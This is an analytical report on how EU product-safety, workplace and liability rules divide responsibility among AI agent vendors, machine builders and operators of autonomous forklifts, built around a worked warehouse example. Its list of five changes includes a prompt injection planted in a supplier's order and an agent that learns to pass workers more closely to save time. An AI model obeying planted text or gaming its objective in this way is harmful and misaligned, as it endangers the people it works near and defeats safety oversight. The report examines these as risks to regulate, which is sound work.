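# Dividing responsibility between AI vendors and operators when an AI agent runs a machine

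## The parties, the machine and one worked example

An AI agent is software, built on a trained model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. When it directs a machine, those actions are physical. For example, an agent with the goal of emptying a lorry by noon might send forklifts down aisles where people also walk. The business that runs the forklifts usually buys the agent and the software that steers them from other firms, then sets both up to suit its building, with speed limits, slow zones and a link to its stock records. If a forklift hurts someone, it is hard to decide who had a legal duty to prevent the injury and who must pay for it, because several firms influenced what the forklift did.

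Three firms matter most. The agent vendor supplies the agent, either to a machine builder or straight to the customer. The machine builder sells the complete machine under its own name and is normally the legal manufacturer, with the main product-safety duties. Another firm can become the manufacturer by making a "substantial modification", a large enough change after sale. The operator is the business that configures and runs the machine. Configuration covers any choice after delivery that changes what the agent does, such as a speed setting, a written instruction, a connected tool or a learning feature.

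In this report, "operator" means the business that uses the machine. European laws use the word in other senses. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines the operator as the person who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. Its "economic operators" are the manufacturer, its authorised representative, the importer and the distributor, but not a business that only uses the machine. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, calls that business the "deployer". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead calls it the "user", and keeps "deployer" for a firm in the middle of the supply chain that adapts a model to a particular use.

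### How an agent directs a machine

Engineers commonly divide the work among three layers that run at different speeds. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls them the task loop, the local control loop and the protection path. In the task loop, a model reads a request (move pallet 14 to bay 3), picks one of the truck's skills, checks whether it worked, and revises the plan if the bay is full. The local control loop is ordinary control software that uses measurements from the truck to turn the current step into motor commands. The protection path monitors for conditions that call for intervention and can slow or stop the movement, whatever commands the other two layers have issued.

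A model takes a variable time to produce an answer, and a truck rolling towards a person cannot wait for it. So the model only proposes actions, and the layers beneath it check whether the truck may carry them out at that moment. In the monograph's design, each task also comes with a lease, a deadline after which the truck ignores the agent's commands unless the supervising software has renewed the lease following a fresh check. When a lease expires, the truck switches to a preset fallback. The right fallback depends on the machine, because a moving base can brake but a gripper with a load in it has to keep holding. A request to cancel a task cannot replace an emergency stop.

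Research systems from this year divide the work between language models and conventional software differently. In *LLM-Based Agentic Exploration for Robot Navigation & Manipulation with Skill Orchestration* (2026), a language model chooses the next move of a robot in a simulated shopping mall, while safety and motion run locally under fixed rules. In *Late Autumn* (2026), agents write the code of a planner for one particular warehouse, because language models fail when they plan paths for many robots directly. The planner itself remains a search algorithm that people can verify. Both are research designs, and commercial suppliers may well divide the work less clearly.

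Where people walk among the machines, the protection path has to detect them. Under the Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machinery must work inside a guarded enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor is giving orders. A safety function is one that serves to remove or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk, such as braking for a pedestrian. The detection device may itself use a trained model to pick out people in camera or laser data, in which case the safety layer beneath the unpredictable planner is not fully predictable either.

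The planner can also make the safety function's task harder without changing the function itself. After a person comes into view, the truck travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes engage and *a* the deceleration. If, for illustration, *t* is half a second and *a* is 1 metre per second squared, a truck needs about 1.9 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second and 3 metres from 2 metres per second. Whoever sets the speed, or picks a route round a blind corner, therefore decides how far ahead the detector must detect a person.

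What each firm can see and alter follows from this division, though contracts move the boundaries. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| | Agent vendor | Machine builder | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Trains or selects it, tests it, can replace it remotely | Sees its outputs and the vendor's documents, seldom its inner workings | Sees what it does on site, cannot alter it |
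| Agent's settings, instructions and connections | Decides which options exist; sees the chosen values only if the agent reports them back | Sets defaults and permitted ranges | Sets them from day to day |
| Control software | Sees the commands it accepts | Writes and updates it | Adjusts a few values, such as top speed |
| Safety functions | Sees at most that a truck has stopped | Designs, tests and locks them | Can test them, and can switch off whatever the builder has left open |
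| The site | Sees what the sensors transmit, if anything | Knows it as it was at installation | Sees it and rearranges it |

### Four kinds of rule

Product-safety rules bind mainly the manufacturer, and mainly before sale. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, design them out or guard against them, and carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the machine meets the legal requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, and much of the AI Act are also product-safety rules.

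A CE marking on a product is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets the EU rules that apply to it. No central body grants the marking, though some products first need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this purpose. According to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance, the manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including components and systems from other suppliers.

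Placing on the market means the first supply of a product in the Union, for distribution or use, in the course of business. It happens once for each individual machine, so two trucks of the same model can have different dates. The CE marking refers only to that moment, even if the truck's agent then receives new software every month.

Workplace rules bind the employer for as long as the machine is in use. The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009) sets the minimum requirements for work equipment. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Minimum health and safety standards while using work equipment*, employers must take every measure to ensure safety. Article 9 of the directive, which IPAF's *What is the legal requirement for training in Europe?* reproduces, requires them to give workers who use the equipment adequate training, including on its risks. Member states may add their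 own rules on installation and use, as long as those rules do not permit changes to a machine that conflict with the Machinery Regulation.

Compensation rules apply once harm has happened. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It covers software and addresses safety-relevant updates. National rules on negligence and accidents at work apply alongside it.

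The vendor, builder and operator can set out in their contracts what they owe one another, including who maintains what, who must warn whom about a change, and who reimburses whom after a claim. Cloud providers publish standard lists like this, called shared-responsibility models, which divide security tasks between provider and customer. An injured worker is not a party to the contracts between the firms.

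All four kinds of rule can apply to the same accident, and they may make different firms responsible. For example, a machine may have been lawful when it was sold but dangerous because of how someone later ran it.

### The warehouse and its five changes

A warehouse firm, the operator, runs a fleet of autonomous forklifts bought from a machine builder. A separate agent vendor supplies the agent that assigns trips and chooses routes and speeds. A machine-learning component on each truck detects people and triggers the brake. The builder's instructions give a permitted range of speeds and mark certain settings as mandatory. One of five things then changes, and soon afterwards a truck fails to stop in time and strikes a temporary worker.

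- Change A: the operator raises the trucks' speed to clear a backlog. The new speed is within the range that the instructions allow.
- Change B: the operator switches off a slow zone around the packing benches, where people cross the aisle all day. The instructions require the zone to stay on.
- Change C: the operator connects a supplier's order system, so that the agent can read incoming orders by itself. An attacker plants text in one of them. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so a planted sentence can act on it like an order, and the agent sends a truck where it should not go.
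- Change D: the operator leaves a learning feature on. Over some weeks the agent shortens the distance it keeps from people, since closer passes save time and none has yet ended badly. (The Machinery Regulation has a phrase for systems that change in this way, "self-evolving behaviour".)
- Change E: the agent vendor replaces the model overnight by remote update. The next morning the trucks take corners differently.

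In changes A, B and C, somebody at the warehouse makes a decision on a particular day, and a manager could in principle have refused it. Change D is less clear, because the decision was to leave a setting alone and the dangerous behaviour developed afterwards. In change E, nobody at the warehouse does anything, and the staff may not know that the model is new.

### Why the accident is hard to attribute

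Suppose a brake hose had burst instead. The defect would still be there a week later, so an investigator could recover the hose, compare it with the drawing, test it on a bench and find out whether someone had made it badly, fitted it badly or failed to replace it.

After the five changes, no such object exists. A truck's behavior depends jointly on the model, the instructions and settings, and the surroundings (the stock in the aisle, the people nearby and the messages coming in). The surroundings change constantly. *Heterogeneous Multi-Expert Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Goal Tasks in Autonomous Forklifts* (2026) assumes that layouts change, so its trucks rely on their own lasers and cameras rather than on perfect knowledge of where everything is.

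Change E shows how this affects blame. The new model may have passed every test the vendor ran, and may drive safely in forty other warehouses. The operator's settings may have caused no trouble for a year with the old model. Last Tuesday the night shift moved a rack. Keeping the old model, choosing a more cautious setting or leaving the rack in place would each have prevented the collision with the worker. The usual test is whether the collision would have happened without a given firm's act, and the answer is no for both the vendor and the operator. Each can show that its own contribution was harmless until it was combined with the other's.

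Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business using an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. They argue that no single actor has a complete picture, because the developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, while the user knows how it is used but may not know its limitations. Their detailed cases are online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the AI Act. They largely set aside physical control systems, because regulation there tends to rest on testing and certification before use. This difference matters because a forklift's builder had to vouch for the whole machine, including suppliers' parts, whereas a bank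 that assembles an AI service from several suppliers may have nobody who vouches for the whole. But the builder vouched for the forklift as it stood at sale, and all five changes come later.

The builder's evidence also applies to only one configuration. *Physical AI* describes a tested release as a bundle of the model's weights, controller settings, firmware, calibration and more, and a change to any one of them can invalidate the test results. Which tests a firm needs depends on what it changed, because a new model and a higher speed undermine different parts of the safety argument. The monograph says that model developers should document capabilities, limitations and versions, integrators should validate interfaces and operating limits, and operators should maintain safeguards and intervention procedures.

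Good records would narrow the problem by linking the model version to what the truck perceived, what the agent decided, what the truck then did, the safety settings in force and any human intervention. In the warehouse, this information would probably be split between firms: the braking data on the truck, the order text in the operator's systems, and the model version and the agent's working with the vendor. Even if all of it is collected, the agent's reasons may remain unknown. A language model will give a plausible explanation of its decision when asked, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation may be false.

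## The Machinery Regulation on self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation makes the builder responsible, at the time of sale, for how the machine may later change itself, as the agent does in Change D. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Each truck reaches the market separately, so a warehouse that buys some trucks in December 2026 and the rest in February 2027 will have trucks under both laws. Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers at Osborne Clarke, point out in their slide deck *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that new machines get no transition period and that the parties cannot contract out of the rules.

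Two annexes deal with learning machines. Annex III contains the design requirements, and Annex I lists the products that need a stricter conformity assessment before sale. Both use the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which the lawmakers did not define. Its meaning is disputed, and this matters in practice because the most common kind of AI component is a model that learns during development and then stays fixed.

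### The hazards a builder must foresee

Annex III opens by requiring the manufacturer, normally the builder, to assess the machine's risks. The manufacturer determines the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse (use that goes against the instructions but may result from readily predictable human behaviour). It then identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and decides whether it has to reduce the risk. If it does, it must first change the design where that will remove the hazard or reduce the risk, then add protective measures such as guards or detectors. It may rely on warnings, training or protective equipment only for the risk that remains.

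For self-evolving machines, the European Union's Machinery Regulation extends the builder's risk assessment to hazards that might arise during the machine's life, if they are foreseeable, when the machine reaches the market, as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour or logic. The builder must include these hazards even if it never considered what its agent might learn.

The word "intended" is harder to apply. It describes the evolution, not the hazard, so a hazard can count even though nobody intends a truck to brush past people. A builder that ships a learning feature to make trips faster intends the trips to change, and must therefore consider the hazards that foreseeably come with faster trips. The builder could reply that it intended shorter routes, and that narrower gaps between trucks and people were a different, unintended evolution. The wording gives that argument some support,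 but it would not help the builder much, because the general duty to identify the machine's hazards is not limited to intended evolution.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that the European Union printed ahead of the articles, help to interpret the rules without creating duties of their own. According to recital 32, the assessment should also address future software updates that are foreseen at the time of sale. Here the lawmakers did write "foreseen", so the duty seems to depend on what the builder actually planned. (An update that nobody planned raises a different question under Article 18, whether the firm that installs it becomes the manufacturer.)

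The assessment also covers interactions between machines that work toward a common end under common control, because they legally count as a single machine. A fleet that one agent dispatches may well qualify. Assessing each truck separately would miss the risk that two trucks trap a worker between them even though each keeps a safe distance.

The builder's one general defence is that, if the state of the art does not allow it to meet an objective of Annex III, it need only come as close as it can. This could matter for a learning system, whose designers may be unable to prove what it will never do. The defence would be weak if the builder could have put a conventional speed or distance limiter underneath the agent.

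### What the control system may not change

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers control systems, and some of its rules apply to every machine, including those without AI. One of these requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. For the forklift, these limits would include the distance at which the detector must find a person and the highest speed from which the brake can still stop the truck in time.

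After that, neither the machine nor the people who work with it may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the rule expressly covers the learning phase. The builder must design the machine so that such changes are impossible, and a prohibition in the manual is not enough. A mandatory slow zone that a shift manager can switch off from a menu, as in Change B, therefore raises a question about the builder's design as well as the manager's decision.

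It is unclear which settings the rule covers. Launer and Karrasch condense it to a ban on shifting the limits of safety functions, which would leave the agent's other settings unrestricted. But the regulation repeats the ban later in the section without mentioning safety functions, next to a rule that the machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where that could be hazardous. The repetition suggests that the ban also covers the planner's settings.

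On that broad reading, the rule is very strict, because the Regulation does not define a hazardous situation and almost any increase in the speed of a loaded truck could lead to one. The workable answer is for the builder to find a range within which it can show that the risk is acceptable, and to lock everything outside it. Change A stays within such a range. If the range was too wide, the fault lies in the builder's assessment.

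Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must meet further requirements, including that they not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". If the truck's task is to move pallets between the dock and the racks, using its forks to push open a jammed door is outside the task, and driving down the canteen corridor is outside the space. The builder has to determine the machine's limits and so makes the first definition, but only the operator knows the layout of the site. In practice the builder would probably supply a tool for drawing the boundary on a site map, and would have to ensure that the agent cannot change it. These limits matter more when the agent is built on a language model, because it can attempt almost anything its connected tools allow.

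It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety. The Regulation does not explain what correcting means. A separate section already requires an emergency stop, so correction presumably goes further, for example to switching learning off or restoring an earlier version of the model. Restoring an earlier version is possible only if somebody has saved it and can reinstall it. If only the agent vendor can do so, the builder needs a contract that requires the vendor to act at any hour.

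Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, also requires the manufacturer, where relevant, to adapt a self-evolving machine so that it responds to people appropriately and communicates to staff what it is going to do and why. A light projected on the floor can show where a truck is heading. Explaining why is harder, because a language model's account of its own reasons may be false.

### Two records for the authorities

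Every machine's control system must support a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and the log must cover five years from each upload. A self-evolving machine's control system must also record the data behind the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and this data must remain available for one year after collection. An investigator could use the log to find which version of the detector was running in March, and the decision record to find how the detector classified the figure in the aisle.

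Both records are kept exclusively to demonstrate conformity with Annex III when a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. Neither the injured worker nor the operator can demand them under this provision, although liability law has its own rules on disclosure. The word "exclusively" seems to limit only the compulsory storage, so firms may keep the same data for other reasons if other laws allow it. A stricter, less likely reading would prevent the builder from using the data to improve the detector or to defend itself in court.

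Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe an imagined accident that shows the effect. A warehouse driver's forklift has an AI system meant to detect imminent collisions and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the brake never engages. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether, for instance, the sensors or the training data were at fault. Under the Regulation, a record of the system's decision may well exist for a year, but an authority would have to ask for it.

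The records also don't have to cover the planner. The five-year log covers safety software, so it need not include a new planning model (Change E), though section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, separately requires the machine to collect evidence of software changes. The one-year record covers safety systems. If the agent learns to pass people more closely, this record could show when the detector detected the worker and when it triggered the brake, but it would not have to show why the truck was so close.

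### When a notified body must assess the system

A builder can assess most machines itself. For the categories in Annex I, Part A, a notified body must be involved in the conformity assessment, even if the builder has followed every relevant standard. Two of the six categories concern learning systems. Item 5 covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A safety component is a part or piece of software that is sold separately to perform a safety function and that the machine can run without. Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, where those systems have not been placed on the market separately.

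A self-evolving camera-based person detector would fall under item 5 if a supplier sells it to several truck makers, and under item 6 if a truck maker developed it for its own trucks. Under Recital 54, installing a component that has already passed third-party assessment does not by itself require the builder to go through another.

Item 6 applies "in respect only of those systems". The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) state that the assessment covers only the embedded systems, not the complete machine. The Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, endorsed this reading in November 2025. The sheets are general guidance for notified bodies and do not bind courts, but on this point they agree with the Regulation's wording.

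The notified body therefore examines the detector, and the builder alone assesses the rest of the truck, including the speeds and routes that the agent may choose. This split affects safety because whether the detector is good enough depends on the truck's speed. A detector that reliably finds a person at 3 metres is good enough for a truck that needs 3 metres to stop, but not if the agent can command a higher speed. The builder assesses whether it can, and no independent party has to check that assessment.

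An agent that only assigns trips and plans routes falls outside both items, because choosing the shortest way to bay 3 does not protect people and so is not a safety function. However, the builder's design of the truck can give the agent a safety function. In the slow zone around the packing benches, for example, conventional control software may limit the truck's speed whatever the agent commands, in which case the limiter performs the safety function. But if the builder relies on an instruction to the agent to "drive slowly near the benches" to protect people, the agent performs the safety function, and the builder needs a notified body if the agent also learns.

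A planner outside Annex I is still subject to Annex III, whose rules on self-evolving behaviour are not limited to safety functions. The table applies these rules to a truck with a separate person detector and assumes that the agent has no safety function.

| Rule | Which systems it covers | Route-planning agent | Learned person detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess hazards from intended evolution | Machines with self-evolving behaviour | Yes, if it learns | Yes, if self-evolving |
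| No hazardous changes to settings or rules | All control systems | Yes, on the wider reading | Yes |
| Defined task and movement space; correction at all times | Self-evolving, autonomous control systems | Yes, if it learns | Yes, if self-evolving |
| Five-year log of software versions | Safety software on any machine | No | Yes |
| One-year record of safety decisions | Software-based safety systems on self-evolving machines | No | Yes, probably even if only the agent learns |
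| Notified body | Self-evolving machine learning that ensures safety functions | No | Yes, if self-evolving |

The last two cells in the row on safety decisions look odd together because the builder may have to record the decisions of an entirely conventional safety system. The requirement applies to the control system of a self-evolving machine, and a planner that learns is enough to make the machine self-evolving.

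### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

A developer usually trains a detector on a large set of images, tests it, and then freezes it, so that its internal values no longer change unless someone retrains it. If a frozen model counts as self-evolving, items 5 and 6 together cover practically every machine-learned safety system; otherwise they cover only the few that keep learning at the customer's site.

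Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the rule broadly. Because the regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, Intertek infers that the law concerns a system's capability, regardless of when the learning took place. On this reading, a trained network has evolved even if it is now static, because its behaviour emerged from data and it responds to situations that nobody programmed. Launer and Karrasch take a narrower view. Their slides list fully trained systems that no longer develop among those outside the rule. They treat self-evolving behaviour, machine learning and a safety function as three separate conditions that must all be present.

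The narrow reading fits ordinary usage better. A system that evolved in a laboratory last year and has been fixed since is not "self-evolving", though Intertek's argument treats it as if it were. Annex I also refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If every machine-learned model were self-evolving, "self-evolving" would be redundant. Boy and Juncker (2024), in *Control systems in the new regulation*, likewise treat self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate properties that together identify the products needing certification. Annex III describes evolution during the machine's life, after sale, and recital 12 describes machines already on the market that can learn to perform new actions.

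The strongest argument for the broad reading is in recital 54, where the lawmakers explain that self-evolving systems need third-party assessment because of characteristics such as data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen detector also depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that still learns. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), published by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, noted while the law was still a proposal that manufacturers must be able to assess the risks of their products, yet the designers of neural networks often could not explain, even afterwards, why a system had behaved as it did. Manufacturers still face this problem when the network is frozen.

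Both sides can cite recital 55, which excludes from third-party assessment software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. The "and" suggests that software must meet both conditions to be excluded. Launer and Karrasch list them as separate exclusions, either of which would be enough, but the wording does not support that. Still, the same recital limits the third-party rules to systems with self-evolving behaviour, and failing to qualify for the exclusion does not make a frozen network self-evolving.

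The drafting history does not settle whether the stricter assessment covers frozen models. The annexes to the Commission's 2021 proposal, available through IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments, listed "Software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems" among the products for stricter assessment. That wording, which is not in the final text, would have covered frozen models, but also every conventional safety program. Recital 55 suggests that lawmakers wanted to exempt conventional programs from the stricter assessment, so the change may have had nothing to do with frozen models.

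A comparison with the AI Act is no more conclusive. Under the Act's definition, an AI system may be adaptive after deployment. Mücke and Hubert (2025) applied this to YOLO, a widely used family of networks that find objects in images, and concluded that a version trained once offline is not adaptive. That supports the narrow reading by analogy. However, the Machinery Regulation's phrase does not include the words "after deployment", which weakens the analogy.

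On balance, the regulation's wording supports the narrow reading, while its purpose supports the broad one. Neither source is a neutral authority, because Intertek sells testing and the lawyers who advise machine builders have clients who would rather avoid it. These interests don't prove either argument wrong.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation was supposed to help. An editorial group began work on it in January 2025 and gave AI-based safety functions to a subgroup that Stefano Boy, of the 2024 article, now leads. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) records such a "wide variety of positions" in that subgroup that its leader wrote a base proposal for the others to comment on. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page by a firm that sells compliance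 software, the draft had still not received full approval in October 2026. On 5 November the Machinery Expert Group endorsed four other chapters, including one that covers protection against corruption and explains the five-year log. The full guide was due by the end of the year, but no date had been set.

Even a finished chapter would not settle what "self-evolving" means, because the guide is non-binding, as the minutes of the Expert Group's April meeting confirm (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). When the group discussed an ambiguity about seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide suggested, and the same would hold for "self-evolving". The Commission could address the question before the courts do, since it has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Regulation by delegated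 act.

Until then, how much the dispute matters to a firm depends on how it sells its detector. A device that detects people and is sold separately is listed in Part B of Annex I even if it uses no AI. According to the Commission's minutes, a manufacturer may certify a Part B product itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has officially listed) that cover all the relevant requirements. Standards for AI are still incomplete, so the supplier of a frozen detector will probably need a notified body on either reading. An ordinary forklift is in neither part of the list. A forklift maker that develops a frozen detector for its own trucks and never sells it separately can assess it alone on the narrow reading but needs a notified body on the broad one. If the maker wrongly relies on the narrow reading, it will have sold trucks without a compulsory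 assessment. Member states set the penalties for that, which can be criminal in serious cases.

### The agent that learns to pass closer

The dispute about frozen models is irrelevant to Change D, since the agent there is still learning and is self-evolving on anybody's reading.

The agent has used up the margin that the truck's brake depended on, though the builder may argue that the safety functions did their job because the brake and detector have not changed. Assume again that the brakes engage after half a second and then slow the truck by 1 metre per second every second. From 1.5 metres per second, the truck takes 2 seconds to stop, and a person walking at the same speed covers 3 metres in that time. If the detector reacts the moment someone 3 metres to the side sets off towards the truck's path, the truck stops just as that person arrives. Someone who starts 1 metre to the side arrives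 after two thirds of a second, when the truck is still moving at about 1.3 metres per second.

It was probably foreseeable at sale, as an intended evolution, that the agent would come to pass people more closely. The builder sold a feature that adjusts the agent's driving to save time, and passing people closely saves time. Engineers know that a learning system exploits whatever its objective leaves unprotected, so a builder that rewards speed without a fixed minimum distance should expect the distance to shrink. The rule against hazardous changes during learning also counts against the builder, and it applies regardless of anyone's intentions. The builder's best reply is that no "setting" or "rule" changed, because a neural network does not store the distance as a number but produces it from millions of internal values. But if that argument succeeded, the lawmakers' express mention of the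 learning phase would cover little.

The limit on task and movement space does not necessarily keep trucks away from workers. A truck that passes a worker at 1 metre is still in the right aisle and carrying its pallet. The builder would have breached this requirement only if it had defined the movement space to include a minimum distance from people, and nothing clearly obliges it to do so. The builder meets the duty to allow correction if somebody can restore the agent's original behaviour at any time, but staff will not do so if they have not noticed that the gaps between trucks and workers are shrinking.

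Whether the builder also needed a notified body depends on its risk assessment. If the assessment relied on the agent to keep trucks away from people, the agent was performing a safety function while learning, and item 6 applied. If a separate limiter enforced a minimum distance, item 6 did not apply to the agent, and the limiter should have prevented the accident from happening as it did.

The Regulation does not require the operator to switch the feature off, but a manager who saw the gaps shrink and did nothing may have breached workplace law. Even if the manual required staff to disable learning wherever people walk, the builder would still have to explain why the feature was on by default, because people predictably leave defaults unchanged. Warnings also come last in the order of protective measures.

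The Machinery Regulation covers software as a product in its own right only if it is a safety component, meaning that it is designed or intended to fulfil a safety function. A vendor whose contract states that its agent is for planning only, and that customers must not rely on it for protection, will normally have no duties under the Regulation, even if its agent learned the dangerous behaviour. The machine's builder is then responsible for a component whose inner workings it may never have seen. The builder can protect itself only by contract, for example with a right to test each version or to limit what the agent may learn.

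### What the rules reward

A builder has a strong reason to put hard limits beneath the agent, because it then has to show only that the limits hold whatever the agent proposes, which ordinary engineering can do. Otherwise, it has to predict what the agent might learn in hundreds of warehouses that the builder has never visited. A locked minimum distance and a locked top speed would together satisfy most of section 1.2.1. They also take the safety function away from the agent, so the agent does not need assessment by a notified body. Change D shows the value of these limits.

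The incentive to freeze models is less clearly good. Freezing a detector prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that keeps learning can lose old abilities as it acquires new ones. Intertek, despite its broad reading, acknowledges that continuous learning brings special problems of this kind. But a frozen detector also cannot adapt when the warehouse changes its lighting or issues new winter coats, and it keeps missing the same people until someone retrains it. Under the narrow reading, some builders can avoid the notified body by freezing their models. The broad reading removes that incentive and pushes builders to use a conventional laser scanner instead of learned detection, even where a trained camera system would recognise people better. According to the notified bodies' sheets, builders who do use learned detection also face a recurring cost, because a type-examination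 certificate, the usual proof that a design has passed, lasts at most five years.

Vendors benefit from keeping their agents away from anything that looks like a safety function and saying so in the contract. This exclusion is useful when it forces the builder to install a proper limiter, but it benefits only the vendor if the builder still relies on the agent in practice.

Much of the burden falls on the operator, who loses flexibility. A warehouse manager may know that nobody walks in the north aisles after ten at night, and that trucks could safely go faster there, but the lock can't adjust for this. Because the builder is responsible for every value within the permitted range, it has a reason to keep the range narrow and to charge for widening it. Competition encourages a wider range, since buyers compare trucks by pallets moved per hour. Limits that are too tight also reduce safety,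 because staff under pressure look for ways around them. The Regulation partly addresses this by requiring that protective devices not be easy to bypass.

Section 1.2.5 offers a partial remedy. A builder may design a machine with several operating modes that need different protective measures, if the builder fits a selector that can be locked in each mode or restricts certain functions to certain staff. The builder could therefore assess a faster mode in advance for aisles closed to pedestrians, and let only the shift manager select it. This would give the operator back some freedom, but only in situations the builder had anticipated before the sale.

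## When a change by the operator makes it the manufacturer

A warehouse manager who wants more freedom than the builder provided can try to change the truck itself. If the change is a substantial modification, Article 18 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation treats the firm that made the change as the manufacturer, with the duties the builder had at the original sale. Article 3(16) defines the term narrowly and excludes many settings that make a truck more dangerous.

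### What counts as a substantial modification

A change is a substantial modification only if all of the following are true:

- Somebody changes the machine by physical or digital means.
- The change comes after the machine's first supply or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- That hazard or risk requires extra protection of a particular kind. Either the machine needs new guards or protective devices that oblige somebody to modify its safety control system, or it needs further measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

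Digital means clearly include new software and probably include a changed setting. Written instructions to the agent are harder to classify. A shift leader telling a language-model agent to fetch one pallet quickly is ordinary use. But a standing instruction to take the shortest route, even past the packing benches, works much like a setting, because it affects every trip until somebody deletes it. The Regulation does not define "modification", so a court would have to decide which instructions count as one.

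For the forklifts, the manufacturer whose foresight matters is the builder. In this condition, "foreseen" more plausibly means that the builder provided for the change as something the customer may do than that the builder merely predicted it. A careful builder will predict that managers switch off slow zones, and will forbid it in the manual. If prediction were enough, nobody could become a manufacturer by doing what the manual forbids, and customers of careless builders would be more likely to become manufacturers than customers of careful ones. The Regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime also supports the first reading, because it lists modifications foreseen by the manufacturer beside ordinary phases such as transport, assembly and dismantling.

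The risk condition sets no minimum increase, so raising the speed of a loaded truck will nearly always meet it. Most changes that don't qualify therefore fail the last condition. A change that requires a new guard or protective device counts only if adding the device means modifying the safety control system. A second laser scanner that triggers the brake needs changes to that system so it can use the scanner's signal, while a steel mesh screen in front of the mast sends no signal and leaves the system as it was. For stability and strength, the definition doesn't mention the control system, so a heavier load that calls for a counterweight can be enough.

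Whether an operator becomes the manufacturer depends on what the change requires, whether or not the operator does it. A warehouse that speeds up its trucks without adding the scanner that the higher speed requires still counts as the manufacturer.

### What the operator takes on

Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. A business must meet all the duties in Article 10 for the modified machine. It must ensure that the truck meets the design requirements in Annex III, write the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment, sign the declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. It must provide instructions for use and keep the documents for at least ten years. If it later has reason to believe that the truck does not conform, it must correct the fault or withdraw the truck. If the truck presents a risk, it must also tell the national authorities.

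A warehouse operator is badly placed to take on the manufacturer's duties. Article 10 requires the truck's builder to keep its technical documentation for the authorities, but customers get only the instructions and the declaration of conformity. The operator might have to reconstruct the safety case for a truck it did not design, directed by a third firm's agent. Authorities can also demand any source code or programming logic in the documentation if they need it to check compliance, and the operator could supply the agent's code only if its contract with the vendor gave it access.

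The assessment may be simple, because the operator can assess an ordinary forklift without outside help. But if the operator solves the speed problem with a person detector that keeps learning, it needs a notified body.

Under Article 18, if the modified machine is part of an assembly and the change affects the safety of that machine alone, the manufacturer's duties cover only that machine, provided that the risk assessment demonstrates this. A warehouse that fits longer forks to three of its twenty trucks could confine its duties to those three. A change to the agent that dispatches all twenty would rarely affect the safety of only some of them.

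The operator declares the modified truck's conformity on its "sole responsibility", but the builder remains responsible for the truck as it was when sold. After an accident, investigators would have to separate the truck's original faults from those the change introduced.

### Three of the warehouse changes

Change A is a digital change made after sale, and the higher speed increases the risk. The operator does not become the manufacturer, because the builder provided for the change.

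Change B is less clear. The builder did not provide for switching off the slow zone around the packing benches, since the instructions required it to stay on, and switching it off plainly raises the risk to people there. It is harder to tell whether the change requires new protection. It makes more sense to judge this with the zone left off than with it switched back on, because the easiest remedy for almost any modification is to undo it. Barriers between the benches and the aisle might be enough, and they are part of the building, not the trucks. The existing detector might also be enough if set to react earlier. If neither works, because people have to keep crossing and the detector's range is too short, each truck needs an additional device connected to its brake, and the operator becomes the manufacturer.

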